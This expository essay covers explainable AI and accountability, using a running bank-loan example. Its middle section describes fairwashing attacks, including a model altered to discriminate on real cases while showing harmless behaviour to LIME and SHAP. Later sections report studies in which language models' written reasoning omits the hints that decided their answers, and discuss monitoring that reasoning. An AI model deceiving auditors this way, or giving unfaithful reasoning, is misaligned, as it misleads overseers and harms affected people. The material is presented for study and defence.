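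An investigator can test whether race affected a loan decision, without following every calculation in a neural network, by submitting the same application with only the race changed. If the decision changes, that may be all the evidence the law requires, and the bank has not had to reveal its model.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues want the explanation system to be separate from the model so that a regulator can test one against the other. Suppose the explanation is that an applicant's income decided the outcome. The regulator can raise the income figure slightly, see whether the model's decision changes as the explanation predicts, and count how often such predictions fail. The law could then require explanations to be accurate in a stated proportion of cases.

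They recommend holding AI systems, for now, to the same standard of explanation as people. Otherwise, a lender could avoid having to explain a refusal by letting software make the decision. But they do not want every decision explained, because explanations take effort that might do more good elsewhere. They think society generally demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, there is reason to suspect an error, and knowing about the error would be useful. The last condition usually means that someone can assign blame or provide compensation. Their argument therefore already assumes something like Bovens's forum.

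Their legal examples also show that accountability and explanation do not always go together. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer can owe damages for a badly designed product no matter how its engineers arrived at the design. A jury can send someone to prison without having to explain why it believed a witness.

### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) dispute that disclosure is the main route to accountability. They argue that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary. Most people cannot read code, and even experts who read it struggle to predict what a program will do. For a learned model, the code may show only how the model was trained, not the rule it learned from the data. Publishing the rule for selecting tax audits can also help cheats avoid them.

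An applicant who has read the bank's published formula may still wonder whether the bank used it in her case. Kroll and colleagues want organizations to be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they announced a set of rules in advance and applied them consistently. Two cryptographic tools let an organization prove this without publishing the rules.

One tool is a commitment, which Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares to a sealed envelope. The bank calculates a short string from its formula and a secret random number, and publishes the string before it takes any applications. Nobody can recover the formula from the string, and the bank cannot later find a different formula that matches it. The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here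 the bank would prove that the formula it committed to gives this applicant a score below 0.

A simplified version for the bank's formula shows how someone can check a calculation without seeing the numbers in it. In hundredths, the formula is 4 × income − 50 × missed payments − 100. One standard way to commit to a number *m* is to publish

C(m) = gᵐ × hʳ (mod p)

where *g*, *h* and *p* are suitable public numbers and *r* is a fresh secret random number. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, because gᵃhʳ × gᵇhˢ = gᵃ⁺ᵇhʳ⁺ˢ. The bank publishes C(4), C(−50) and C(−100). The refused applicant has an income of 30 and one missed payment, so she calculates

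C(4)³⁰ × C(−50)¹ × C(−100)

The result is a commitment to her score in hundredths, 4 × 30 − 50 − 100 = −30, although she knows none of the bank's three numbers. The bank can reveal the −30 and the matching random number, and she can check that they fit the commitment. They would not fit if the bank had used another formula for her. Every applicant starts from the same three published commitments, so the bank cannot secretly use a stricter formula for some applicants.

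If the bank revealed exact scores, three applicants who compared theirs could usually work out the whole formula. The bank would therefore use a zero-knowledge proof to show only that an applicant's score is below 0. It could also show that it ignores postcodes by committing to a weight for them and opening only that commitment to reveal that the weight is zero.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a protocol that uses cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to create logs of automated decisions whose integrity anyone can check. *AUDIT* applies the idea to secret surveillance orders. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they have done and prove that their actions are consistent, which gives the public some assurance without alerting the targets.

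This kind of proof is about the bank's conduct, which an attribution reveals little about. It can also expose a mistake in the applicant's file. If she has never missed a payment, her own calculation produces a commitment to a score of 20, and the bank cannot prove that this score is below 0.

But she still doesn't learn why she was refused, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. The bank could prove that it applied the same unjust formula to everybody. The proofs also need a lot of computing power. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a system that lets auditors query a model they cannot see. Its developers called it a first step and still wanted to make it more efficient and extend it beyond logistic regression, a model about as simple as the bank's formula.

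### Explanations that hide discrimination

If a regulator relies on explanations to find discrimination, a company that discriminates has a reason to manipulate them. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) tested how easily a company could do so. One model used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and another used criminal records from Florida to predict who would reoffend. The paper measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who got a particular prediction. It compared men with women in the census data, and two racial groups in the criminal records.

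They imagined a group of people suing over the model's decisions and demanding an explanation. Their program, LaundryML, looked for short lists of if-then rules that imitated the model but appeared fairer. It gave each list a penalty:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Raising β makes the program care more about looking fair and less about describing the model. The researchers generated 50 lists for each setting, kept those that were at most half as unfair as the model, and chose the one that agreed with it most often:

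| | Census income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the chosen explanation | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Agreement between explanation and model | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance of gender or race in the model | 2nd | 5th |
| Importance of gender or race in the explanation | Last | 13th |

The second explanation is not very convincing, since it gives the wrong result for a quarter of the people suing, and a lawyer who checked it against their actual decisions would notice. Individual complaints were easier to deflect, because an explanation has to match only one decision. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women and 285 Black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions. With β at 0.9, they found an explanation for each person that matched the prediction. The explanations for the women showed no unfairness, and those for the defendants showed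 at most half as much as the model did.

LaundryML leaves the model unchanged and produces a misleading explanation of it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues instead altered the model so that ordinary explanation software would misdescribe it even when run honestly.

Their attack exploits the way LIME and SHAP test a model on invented cases. LIME might add random noise to each of the refused applicant's inputs, producing someone with an income of 30.8 and 0.4 missed payments. No real applicant has missed 0.4 of a payment, so a program can learn to recognize such cases. The researchers trained one and used it to alter a model so that it discriminated when a case looked real and based its decision on something harmless when the case looked invented. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly tested the harmless behaviour.

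In each experiment, the original model used nothing but race or gender. The table shows how often the attack removed that input from first place in the explanation, when the harmless part of the model relied on a single other input:

| Data | What the model really used | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 American communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
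| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 after it. The attack was less effective against SHAP, succeeding in only 67 percent of cases for the defendants and 71 percent for the communities when the harmless part used a combination of two inputs. Attacking SHAP also made the discrimination less consistent, because the switch sometimes misclassified real people as invented ones. The altered models agreed with the originals on 75 to 91 percent of real cases, compared with 100 percent when the target was LIME.

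A bank may be able to hide discrimination without building anything, by choosing which explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours a particular demographic group. A rejected applicant would have received the loan if she had belonged to that group, or if her income had been twice as high. The bank sends her only the second explanation, which may be true but leaves out the fact she would need to contest the decision.

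### How a regulator could respond

These experiments show what a dishonest company could do, but they don't measure how many companies do it. Models that Slack and colleagues designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a regulator could make deception harder by not telling the company in advance which method it will use. A regulator with access to the software might also find the switch and ask what it is for.

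The simplest check is to look at real decisions. Slack and colleagues' original model for the Florida data labelled every African American defendant high-risk and nobody else. The version that fooled LIME made the same decisions, so comparing the two groups would have shown high-risk rates of 100 and 0 percent without an explanation method. In the census experiment, the model's unfairness of 0.13 was also visible in its decisions, whatever the rule list showed.

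Some researchers are trying to make explanations more reliable. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to foil the attack on LIME and SHAP. For misleading rule lists, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues propose in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) measuring the range of unfairness among all the explanations that closely match a model. If these are all about equally unfair, the company has little room to choose a flattering one. But the paper also found that the misleading explanations worked for people outside the original group and could be transferred to other models, which suggests that detection is harder.

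In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) draw the stronger conclusion that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reasons fairly, because observed data alone cannot show what the model would do if only a person's group were different. This is a good reason to refuse a fairness certificate based only on LIME or SHAP. Explanations can still be useful to an investigator, who may only need a reason to look further.

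A bank that uses its two-input formula does not need a separate explanation that could differ from the model. The bank could still show the regulator a false formula, but a published commitment would make that detectable.

### Can an applicant show that a refusal was mistaken?

Even an honest explanation may not help an applicant prove that the bank made a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. A letter advising the applicant to earn 7.5 thousand more offers her recourse, on the assumption that the refusal was correct. To contest the refusal, she needs evidence that the bank should have approved her as she was.

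The three researchers judge the bank's decisions by its own standard. Suppose it wants to lend to everyone with more than a 90 percent chance of repaying. Its network only estimates that chance, so refusing the applicant is a mistake if the true chance for someone with her details is above 90 percent. The researchers prove that if an explanation conflicted with common sense, she could usually infer only that there was an error somewhere among similar cases.

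For example, a counterfactual might show that the network refuses her at an income of 37.4 thousand and approves her at 37.5. If two applicants this similar should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. There may also be no mistake, because any cut-off creates pairs like this, including the one in the bank's original formula. LIME might show that a higher income lowers her score. If that makes no sense, some of the network's estimates for applicants similar to her are wrong, but her refusal could still be right.

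Their third case is less persuasive. An Anchors explanation might show the applicant that the network refuses almost anyone like her who has missed a payment, while she believes that her high income is reason enough to approve her. They conclude that this too shows only that the network errs in some case close to hers. But if her income is sufficient reason under the bank's standard, her own refusal seems mistaken by definition. She still needs proof that it is sufficient, which the explanation does not provide.

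Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think should persuade a bank to reverse a decision. One is an error in the data. If the bank recorded a missed payment that an applicant never missed, and the model approves her once that record is removed, the bank has to accept her complaint or doubt its own model. To show this, she would need to see her data and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

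Another is evidence that the model did not consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence cannot increase a model's average number of mistakes if the model makes the best possible use of it. But the bank's network may have no input for a job contract, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the contract matters.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 networks on the same loans, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random starting weights, and 40 of them would approve her. Either those 40 or the other 60 are wrong about her, so a network picked at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

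The disagreement among the networks shows that her result depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for someone at the bank to look at her application again. It does not mean that her refusal has a 40 percent chance of being mistaken. The bank's network is one of the 60 that refused her, and if refusal is correct, all 60 are right. The networks could also share a flaw, so that they all give the same result and are all wrong.

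The case against explanations is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. If the applicant has bank statements proving that she never missed a payment, she can complete the first kind of evidence with a counterfactual showing that the recorded missed payment decided her case. A counterfactual about income would not help her, so she is better off asking her own questions than receiving one explanation the bank chose.

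An accurate decision can also be unlawful. If a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved her had she been a man, she has strong grounds for a complaint, whatever her chance of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, but their argument shows that she cannot generally use LIME, counterfactuals or Anchors to find out whether the bank misjudged her ability to repay.

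They also acknowledge that their proposals assume the bank wants to correct its mistakes. They leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the bank's and the applicant's interests conflict, so the applicant would still need what Bovens calls a forum.

### Outcome tests, audits and records

Explanation is only one source of evidence a forum can use. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare it with statistical evidence and with mathematical guarantees, which they consider the best option in the rare cases where people can state a problem precisely. Explanation suits problems that nobody can fully specify in advance, where the inputs may also be wrong. A forum can combine several tools, since each answers a different question:

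| Tool | What the forum can learn about the bank | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a decision | Which details led to one refusal | Whether a whole group fares worse |
| Outcome test | Whether approval rates differ between groups | Why they differ, or whether one refusal was mistaken |
| Audit | How the system performs on the auditor's own tests | How it behaves after later changes |
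| Documentation | Who chose the data, model and cut-off, and why | Whether the system works as described |
| Log | Which inputs and model version led to a decision | Whether the decision was justified |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether the bank applied the rule it committed to | Whether the rule is a good one |

A clever explanation can't easily skew an outcome test, because the test uses the decisions themselves. The test can also reveal discrimination that shows up only across many cases, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that such statistics can't be used to assign blame for a particular decision. They also reveal little about mistaken refusals, since the bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

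Outcome tests can also conflict with privacy, because an organization that collects as little personal data as possible may find it harder to show that it does not discriminate. A bank that does not record its applicants' ethnicity, for example, cannot compare approval rates by group, even though its network may have inferred ethnicity from postcodes or shopping habits. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want the law to let organizations collect such information, provided they use it only to check the system.

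Documentation and logs record what the bank did better than an attribution does, but only if someone keeps them. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can often give them later. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that AI systems, by contrast, do not automatically store information about their decisions, so developers have to decide in advance what to keep. Keeping everything would help an applicant contest a refusal, but it would also leave more personal data for someone to steal.

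The records needed to explain an AI decision are often spread across several companies. In November 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published Jankov and Piernot's analysis *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, which argues that the organization that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. The decision may have involved one company's model, another's data and a third's software before an employee saw it. Company logs often record what went into an AI service and what came out, but leave out the model's version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved and the thresholds applied to its output.

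Suppose the bank rents its scoring model and the supplier updates it in July. An applicant whom the bank refused in May complains in September. If nobody kept the old version, SHAP can only be run on the current one, and it will explain a score that the bank didn't use to refuse her. If a cryptographic commitment to each version had been published, she could check that a model the supplier produced later was the one used in May, but somebody would still have to store that model. The bank could require this in its contract with the supplier, along with a right to see the records when a customer complains.

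A forum does not have to excuse a bank that has lost its evidence. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that when records are missing, American courts can already assume that the information would have counted against the party that should have provided it, or hold that party liable for keeping unreasonably poor records. Either response could help an applicant win her case without an explanation of the model, and would give banks a reason to keep better records.

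## Where do researchers draw the field's boundaries?

Researchers disagree about what explainable AI should include. Some want to keep post-hoc explanations out of decisions that seriously affect people, and would use only models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Others want to study the organization that uses a model as well as the model itself. Most researchers who trace the computations inside language models call their work mechanistic interpretability instead. Whether the field includes accountability depends largely on where researchers draw its boundary, because examining a model's internals cannot show who has to answer for its use.

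### Does "interpretability" mean one thing?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a paper at the first ICML workshop on interpretability, Lipton (2016) questioned whether the workshop had a definite subject. He observed that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term had no clear meaning. After reading the literature, he concluded that the term referred to several different things.

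Lipton began with what researchers wanted from interpretability. Some wanted to trust a model, form hypotheses about causes, or know whether the model would work in new conditions. Others wanted useful information for a human decision-maker, or fair and ethical decisions. He found that people asked for interpretability when the score used to judge a model left out something they cared about. The bank can measure how often its network predicts repayment correctly, but it can't easily put a number on whether its decisions are lawful and ethical.

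One of his examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it might have withheld the treatment that had kept them alive. Using the pattern would have improved the model's score on past records, but a doctor who saw the pattern could have recognized the danger.

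He then separated the properties that researchers had called interpretability. They give different verdicts on the same model:

| What "interpretable" might mean | The bank's two-input formula | A linear formula with 10,000 inputs | The bank's neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | Yes | No | No |
| Each input and number has an intuitive meaning | Yes | Only if all the inputs do | No |
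| Training reliably reaches one best solution | Yes | Yes, with enough data | No guarantee |
| A separate method can give useful information about its decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a very large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The weights of even a small linear model can mislead. In a model that predicts flu, for example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

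If the first property defines the field, LIME and SHAP fall outside it, whereas the last would include almost any research that tells people something about a model. Human decisions are interpretable only in the last sense, because people can give reasons for them but nobody can follow the calculations in their brains. Someone who wants AI to be as interpretable as a person is therefore asking for post-hoc explanations.

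In his paper, Lipton gives accountability as a reason for wanting interpretability. He thought a legal right to an explanation would be useful only if people could disprove the explanation's claims when they were wrong, and then had a way to get the decision changed. An explanation method could meet the first condition, but the second depends on the organization using it.

### Testing explanations instead of defining them

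Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, hoped to make progress through measurement. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. They complained that researchers usually judged whether a method achieved this by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation:

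- In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do a real task. The bank could test whether its loan officers catch more mistaken refusals when they have explanations.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. Volunteers might see an explanation and an applicant's details, then try to predict the model's decision.
- A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A measurable property, such as the number of rules in a list, stands in for how understandable an explanation is.

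The last kind takes the least work, but it depends on evidence from the other two. Counting rules is a reasonable test only if somebody has already shown that people understand shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table of real tasks and explanation methods, with each cell showing how well people did a task using a method. Patterns in the table could then help predict which method would suit a new task. Filling in the table would take a lot of work, because each cell would need its own experiment.

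"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017) argues that not every AI system needs an explanation. A program that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need one, either because its mistakes have minor consequences or because long experience has shown that it works. People need explanations when they can't completely specify what they want from a system. A bank might want its model to be fair without being able to list every kind of unfairness in advance.

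Most privacy research can reasonably be placed outside explainable AI because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out, privacy researchers had formal definitions of what they wanted and had made progress "without the need for interpretability". For example, a bank can prove that its training method satisfies differential privacy without understanding the resulting network. Interpretability becomes useful for privacy questions that the formal definitions don't cover, as when an auditor has to judge whether the bank should be using postcodes.

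The proposal gave researchers a common vocabulary for evaluation but did not settle what counts as a good explanation. In their 2023 manifesto for the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and 17 colleagues still found no accepted standard. They cited a survey in which only 36 of 127 works on counterfactual explanations had included an evaluation with people. Automated tests are much easier to obtain, and the software package Quantus offers more than 30. But their results are weak evidence of understanding unless someone has compared them with how people perform.

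### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Cynthia Rudin accepts that people need to understand high-stakes models but rejects the most common approach, which is to explain black-box models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should instead use inherently interpretable models.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of a black box's behaviour. If the imitation were perfect, she argues, it could replace the black box. So an explanation that people still need alongside the black box must sometimes be wrong, and its readers cannot tell when. The decision trees that TREPAN produced in the 1990s had this problem.

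An explanation can also match every output and still be false. Suppose a model predicts whether people will be arrested again after leaving prison, using only their age and criminal history. In American data both are correlated with race, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race. The second model would seem to show that the first labelled someone dangerous because he was black, although the first model never received his race.

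Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on it. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions". But ProPublica also reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. That finding comes from comparing outcomes and does not depend on how COMPAS works, so her criticism does not affect it.

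Complicated models that need many inputs also create more opportunities for data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1 percent of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The figure would be about 39 percent for the bank's fifty-input network and only 2 percent for its two-input formula. Rudin reports that a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

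Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them, and rejects DARPA's notional chart of the trade-off. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 percent. But the team could understand the simpler models well enough to notice errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had recorded it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were simple ones.

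Rudin's claim is narrower than her paper's title suggests, applying mainly to data organized into meaningful inputs, such as income and missed payments. She acknowledges that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition, although she thinks designers can make even these models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. She had never come across a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box, but accepted that one might exist.

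In a 2023 paper that the manifesto cites, Barnaby Crook, Maximilian Schlüter and Timo Speith argued that the trade-off depends on the subject area, the risks and the resources available. This is largely compatible with Rudin's position. The bank can train a simple model and a network on the same loans, and if they do equally well, it has little reason to choose the network. A hospital looking for tumours in scans may not have a simple model of comparable accuracy.

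The argument that explanations must be wrong is also weaker for some methods than for others. It applies to decision trees and formulas that imitate a black box, but the bank can check a counterfactual by running the network again. If the network approves the applicant at an income of 37.5 thousand, the counterfactual is true. It is still incomplete, and Rudin shows how little an incomplete explanation can reveal. In one example, a network's heatmaps of the image regions that supported the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same photograph of a dog looked essentially the same.

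If researchers adopted Rudin's boundary, LIME and SHAP would have little place in high-stakes decisions. The field's institutions have not adopted it. DARPA funded both interpretable models and post-hoc methods, and IJCAI's 2025 workshop on explainable AI had a special track for interpretable machine learning. But her criticism has become part of the field. *Special Track on Explainable AI–Guided Learning* (XAI-GL 2026) warns that post-hoc methods separate explanation from prediction and may not reflect a model's true reasoning.

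Rudin also suggests that people could detect and avoid privacy problems more easily with an interpretable model. That is plausible for the bank's own auditors, but attackers can read the model too, and a decision tree can expose the records it was trained on. The larger obstacle to her proposal is that a company that sells individual predictions could lose its income if everyone had the three rules. She sees no solution to this except through policy.

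### Studying models or studying people

Rudin and the people she criticizes mostly disagree about which models and methods to use. Tim Miller, who co-wrote the 2017 workshop paper accusing AI researchers of building explanations for themselves, thought these researchers were neglecting half of the subject. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), he described explainable AI as a problem of interaction between people and machines, and warned that the solution was not just "more AI". He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew four main conclusions.

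People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may mean "instead of approving me", in which case her low income could be a good answer. But if she means "why did you refuse me when you approved my brother, who earns the same?", her income can't explain the difference. People also expect one or two causes selected from many, so most applicants aren't asking for a list of how much each of a model's fifty inputs contributed.

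Miller also concludes that people usually find a probability unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with a cause. If the bank tells the applicant that most people like her fail to repay, she will probably still want to know why they fail. Miller also finds that people adapt an explanation to what they think the listener already knows. The applicant knows that she earns 30 thousand, for example, but may not know that the bank has recorded a missed payment.

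This research helps explain why counterfactuals appeal to people, and it is still influential. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) uses Miller's account to study explanations as part of a dialogue between people and programs that interpret images.

But a field that judged explanations only by how well they suited people could end up rewarding convincing falsehoods. Miller himself notes that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. Longo and colleagues warn that a doctor may reject correct advice because its explanation is poor, or accept wrong advice because its explanation is persuasive. Researchers therefore need to test both whether people understand an explanation and whether it accurately describes the model.

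### Explaining the organization around the model

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl extended the study of people in 2020 with a proposal they called human-centred explainable AI. They argued that researchers should consider the social setting in which people use a system, since an employee rarely deals with an AI recommendation alone. Colleagues have handled earlier recommendations, managers have set targets, and customers have circumstances that are missing from the model's data.

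In 2021 Ehsan, Riedl and colleagues tested an example of this with 29 people who used or worked on AI systems. In their imaginary scenario, a salesperson sees a price recommended by an AI system, along with a record of which colleagues had responded to earlier recommendations, what they had done, when and why. A loan officer might similarly see the applicant's score of −0.3 along with a note that a colleague approved a similar applicant last month because a postal strike had caused the missed payment.

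Participants thought this kind of information would help them judge when to rely on the AI. However, the researchers interviewed them about an invented situation, so the study does not show that the information would improve real decisions.

This wider boundary takes in part of accountability. A record of who overrode a score and why describes the bank's conduct, which SHAP values do not. A regulator or court could use the record to question the people involved. The record also creates a privacy problem that does not come from the model, because it contains employees' names and perhaps remarks about customers. Ehsan and colleagues listed privacy among the risks of their own proposal.

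The British guidance on explaining AI decisions also covers the people responsible for a system, but it mainly addresses organizations that owe the public explanations. Ehsan and colleagues focused mostly on employees who use AI at work. A bank could give its loan officers a full account of past decisions and still send the applicant an uninformative letter.

### Mechanistic interpretability as a method and a community

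Mechanistic interpretability, the search for the computations inside a neural network, extends research in the opposite direction, further into the model. Whether this makes it part of XAI depends partly on what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word:

| Use of "mechanistic" | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's internal representations |
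| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

Their example of the narrow technical use is the discovery of how a language model continues the sequence "ABABA". One component finds an earlier A, another picks out the letter that came after it, and together they lead the model to predict B. Researchers can show that these components cause the prediction by changing or disabling them and observing the effect. LIME does not qualify even under the broad technical use, because it works only with a model's inputs and outputs.

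Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the cultural uses to a historical accident. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 for research on networks that process images. He wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, the heatmaps that highlight influential parts of an image, which other researchers had begun to distrust. His approach was new in research on image networks. In 2021, after moving to the AI company Anthropic, he and his colleagues turned to language models. But specialists in natural language processing had been examining the internals of these models since about 2016, and had held a popular annual workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

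The newcomers often came from outside the discipline, and many worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their findings on blogs, in forums such as LessWrong, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. When they began to publish at academic conferences, language-processing researchers accused them of reinventing existing methods.

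The label "mechanistic" sometimes depended more on who did the research than on the methods they used. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the area, classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for it.

Researchers disagree on how far the two communities have merged. Saphra and Wiegreffe thought that language-processing researchers were increasingly adopting the term, partly because it attracted students and funding. A year later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote that academics had not broadly adopted it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe previously scattered communities as increasingly converging under the term. Saphra co-wrote that survey, so the survey is itself some evidence of convergence.

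These communities are converging, but that does not make them part of XAI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability and XAI can each claim some of the other field's work. Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one approach within interpretability, and trace its history from Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in the 1980s to modern language models. They also include research from the 1990s that extracted finite-state machines from trained networks. That research is closely related to rule extraction, which XAI researchers count among their field's predecessors. Longo and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability as a promising way to explain large generative models.

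Their institutions still differ. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and safety organizations such as Apollo Research, as well as from universities. Much mechanistic interpretability research appears outside academic journals and conferences. Barez and colleagues use colours to distinguish formally published research from research that has not been peer reviewed.

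The intended users also differ. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and hope it will help people predict and control what models do. Their main audience is developers and evaluators with access to the model, who might use this research to find out whether a language model had inferred an applicant's ethnicity from her shopping habits. That could be valuable evidence for a regulator, but the applicant would need someone to explain it to her and someone with the power to act on it.

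The survey also covers methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. These methods, like explanations that show applicants other people's files, are useful for a company's internal privacy checks but risky to release.

### Does a language model's reasoning explain its answer?

The reasons a language model gives for its answers may not describe how it produced them, so researchers may still need special explanation methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the size of the result, while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn in school.

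That explanation came after the decision, but many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the bank asks one to assess an application, and it writes that the applicant has missed a payment and earns less than average, so the bank should refuse. This resembles a MYCIN explanation. However, MYCIN's explanations came from a record of the rules it had applied, while a language model may be influenced by things it does not write down.

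A good argument for taking a language model's written reasoning seriously is that it can affect the answer, which a LIME explanation cannot do. The model produces its output piece by piece, and everything it has written becomes part of the input for the next piece. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this effect by inserting mistakes into models' reasoning and checking whether the answers changed. They found that how much the models relied on their reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

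Other experiments test whether the reasoning leaves out something important. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a user's suggested answer to multiple-choice questions. The models often switched to that answer even when it was wrong, and gave reasons that did not mention the suggestion. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length. They inserted hints into questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Fluent, detailed reasoning can therefore leave out what decided the answer. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

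In the 2025 position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Fazl Barez and colleagues concluded that a model's written reasoning should not count as an explanation unless researchers have checked it against the model's computations. A large group of safety researchers led by Tomek Korbak was more hopeful that year. They argued that on hard enough tasks a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, so people who monitor the text have a good chance of noticing dangerous plans. They also warned that changes in training could remove this advantage.

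These positions are compatible because they concern different uses. Someone watching for dangerous behaviour benefits whenever the reasoning reveals it, even if it sometimes doesn't. The refused applicant needs to know whether the stated reasons are the ones that decided her case. If the reasoning mentions her postcode, she has something to question, but if it doesn't, she cannot conclude that her postcode was irrelevant. A regulator would learn more by changing only the postcode on the application and comparing the answers, with several runs for each version because a language model's output can vary from one run to the next.

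A model's written reasoning also raises familiar questions about privacy and confidentiality. Tommaso Green and colleagues (2025) found that models often repeated users' private details in their reasoning, even when the final answer left those details out. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, partly for competitive reasons. This made it even harder for outsiders to check whether the reasoning matched the answer.

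### Privacy and accountability in the field's own agenda

In a 2024 manifesto, Longo and colleagues set out an agenda for XAI of 27 open problems in nine groups. Longo's co-authors include established XAI researchers such as Riccardo Guidotti, who led one of the 2018 surveys, and Freddy Lecue, who spoke at the 2017 workshop in Melbourne. Some of the problems concern explanation methods, such as how to make attributions more stable. Others include detecting plagiarism and the danger that a future superintelligent system might deceive people with false explanations.

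The manifesto keeps privacy and accountability separate from explainability when it discusses trustworthy AI. It uses the European list of seven requirements and states that XAI alone is not enough to make a system trustworthy. It also criticizes the contradiction between researchers who describe trustworthiness as the main goal of XAI and those who describe XAI as a part of trustworthiness.

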